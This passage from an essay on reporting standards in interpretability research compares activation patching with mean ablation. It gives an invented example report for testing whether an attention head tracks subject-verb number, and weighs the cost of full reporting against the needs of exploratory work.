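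They also call the intervention an ablation, although it strengthens attention instead of removing it. At one point they describe the two heads as favouring the false answer. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025), another re-examination, describes the strengthened heads as supporting the fact, which fits the result. A reader who saw "ablation" and set the heads to zero would run nearly the opposite experiment.

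Dotsinski and colleagues mostly used the same type of intervention and changed the models and prompts, so their study does not show whether the finding depends on the intervention.

### A report for one cross-mechanism test

The table gives a compact report of an invented test, with effects in logits.

| Entry | Report |
|---|---|
| Claim | Head 6.2 tells the model whether the subject is singular or plural when it chooses the verb after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". |
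| Model and measure | A 12-layer model with 144 heads; exact version, code and results for each prompt archived. The measure is the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the other verb, which averages 2.8 without intervention. |
| Component | The output of head 6.2 at the last token |
| Patch | Insert the head's output from the same phrase with the subject's number changed. Prediction: the measure falls by at least 0.60 more than under the null. |
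| Mean ablation | Insert the head's average output at the last token of 1,000 other phrases, half singular and half plural. Prediction: a fall of at least 0.30 more than under the null, because the average should lie about halfway between singular and plural. |
| Prompts | 640 pairs from 40 templates. Excluded: 38 pairs where the model preferred the wrong verb for either phrase. Analysed: 602. |
| Nulls | Patch: output from a phrase with a different subject of the same number, rescaled to make a change of equal length. Ablation: the same change with its coordinates shuffled, averaged over ten shuffles. |
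| Patch result | 0.84, null 0.06, difference 0.78 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.90) |
| Ablation result | 0.21, null 0.05, difference 0.16 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.24) |
| Positive control | Both interventions on head 8.4, which earlier work linked to verb number. Differences from the null: 0.95 (0.81 to 1.09) and 0.38 (0.29 to 0.47). |
| Sites searched | All 144 heads, by patching 200 pairs from other templates. Head 6.2 had the largest effect. |
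| Failure criterion | The claim fails if either interval lies entirely below its predicted minimum. |
| Changes to the plan | One change to the exclusion rule, before any test results existed |
| Verdict | The claim fails, because ablation had about half the minimum predicted effect. The patch supports a narrower claim, that changing the head's output can shift the choice of verb. |

The verdict depends most on the predicted minimum effect for ablation. The interval for the ablation effect excludes zero, so without that minimum the result would look like a second confirmation. An outsider also needs to know that the researchers set the minimum before they saw the result.

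The inputs used to compute the average matter almost as much. If they were all plural, ablation would barely change the head's output on plural phrases, so a reader would learn little about the head from a small effect there. Without the positive control, a reader could attribute the low ablation result to the method.

Without the number of sites searched, readers can't tell whether the patch result came from a planned test or was the best of 144 attempts. Omitting the exclusions could hide a problem like the missing answers in the reproduction. With results for each prompt, an outsider can recompute the intervals and try another exclusion rule without running the model. Other omissions are less serious. Without the random seeds, for example, a rerun would draw different shuffles and give slightly different figures, but the verdict should not change.

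### Is this worth the cost for exploratory work?

Full reporting can take a lot of work. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), every paid experiment has a dated plan, three automatically scored registers track the plans, methods and limitations, and a script checks numbers in the text against the results. Reproducing someone else's work is also slow. After reorganising and correcting the original code, Dotsinski and colleagues used 57 hours of computing time on their final results and another 40.5 on testing and failed runs.

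Sometimes an audit demands more of the researchers' time than of computing time. The invented test would need about 18,000 runs of the model, including nulls and controls, compared with about 29,000 for the scan that found head 6.2. Most of the extra effort would go into working out predictions, building controls and writing up the results.

Some useful checks take little extra work. Li and colleagues' split by token type reuses predictions the experiment has already collected, if the researcher saved which token was correct each time. They also developed a way to flag risky pairs of texts by comparing their tokens before running any model. When they tested it on new pairs, the results matched all nine of its high-risk and low-risk predictions, although they had set the thresholds for a match after seeing earlier results.

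Lan and colleagues answer the objection that standards could stifle new ideas by saying that guidelines should set only minimal requirements. Minimal requirements suit exploratory patching, where a researcher scanning for interesting heads often has no basis yet for predicting an effect size. Requiring a prediction and a positive control for every head would discourage researchers from scanning or lead them to make meaningless predictions.

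Exploratory work should still record whatever would be hard to reconstruct later, including the exact replacement values, every site tried, the excluded prompts and the result for each prompt. Most of this can be saved automatically. Predictions, matched nulls and positive controls can wait until the researcher wants to claim that a particular component does a particular job, as long as the report labels the earlier results exploratory.
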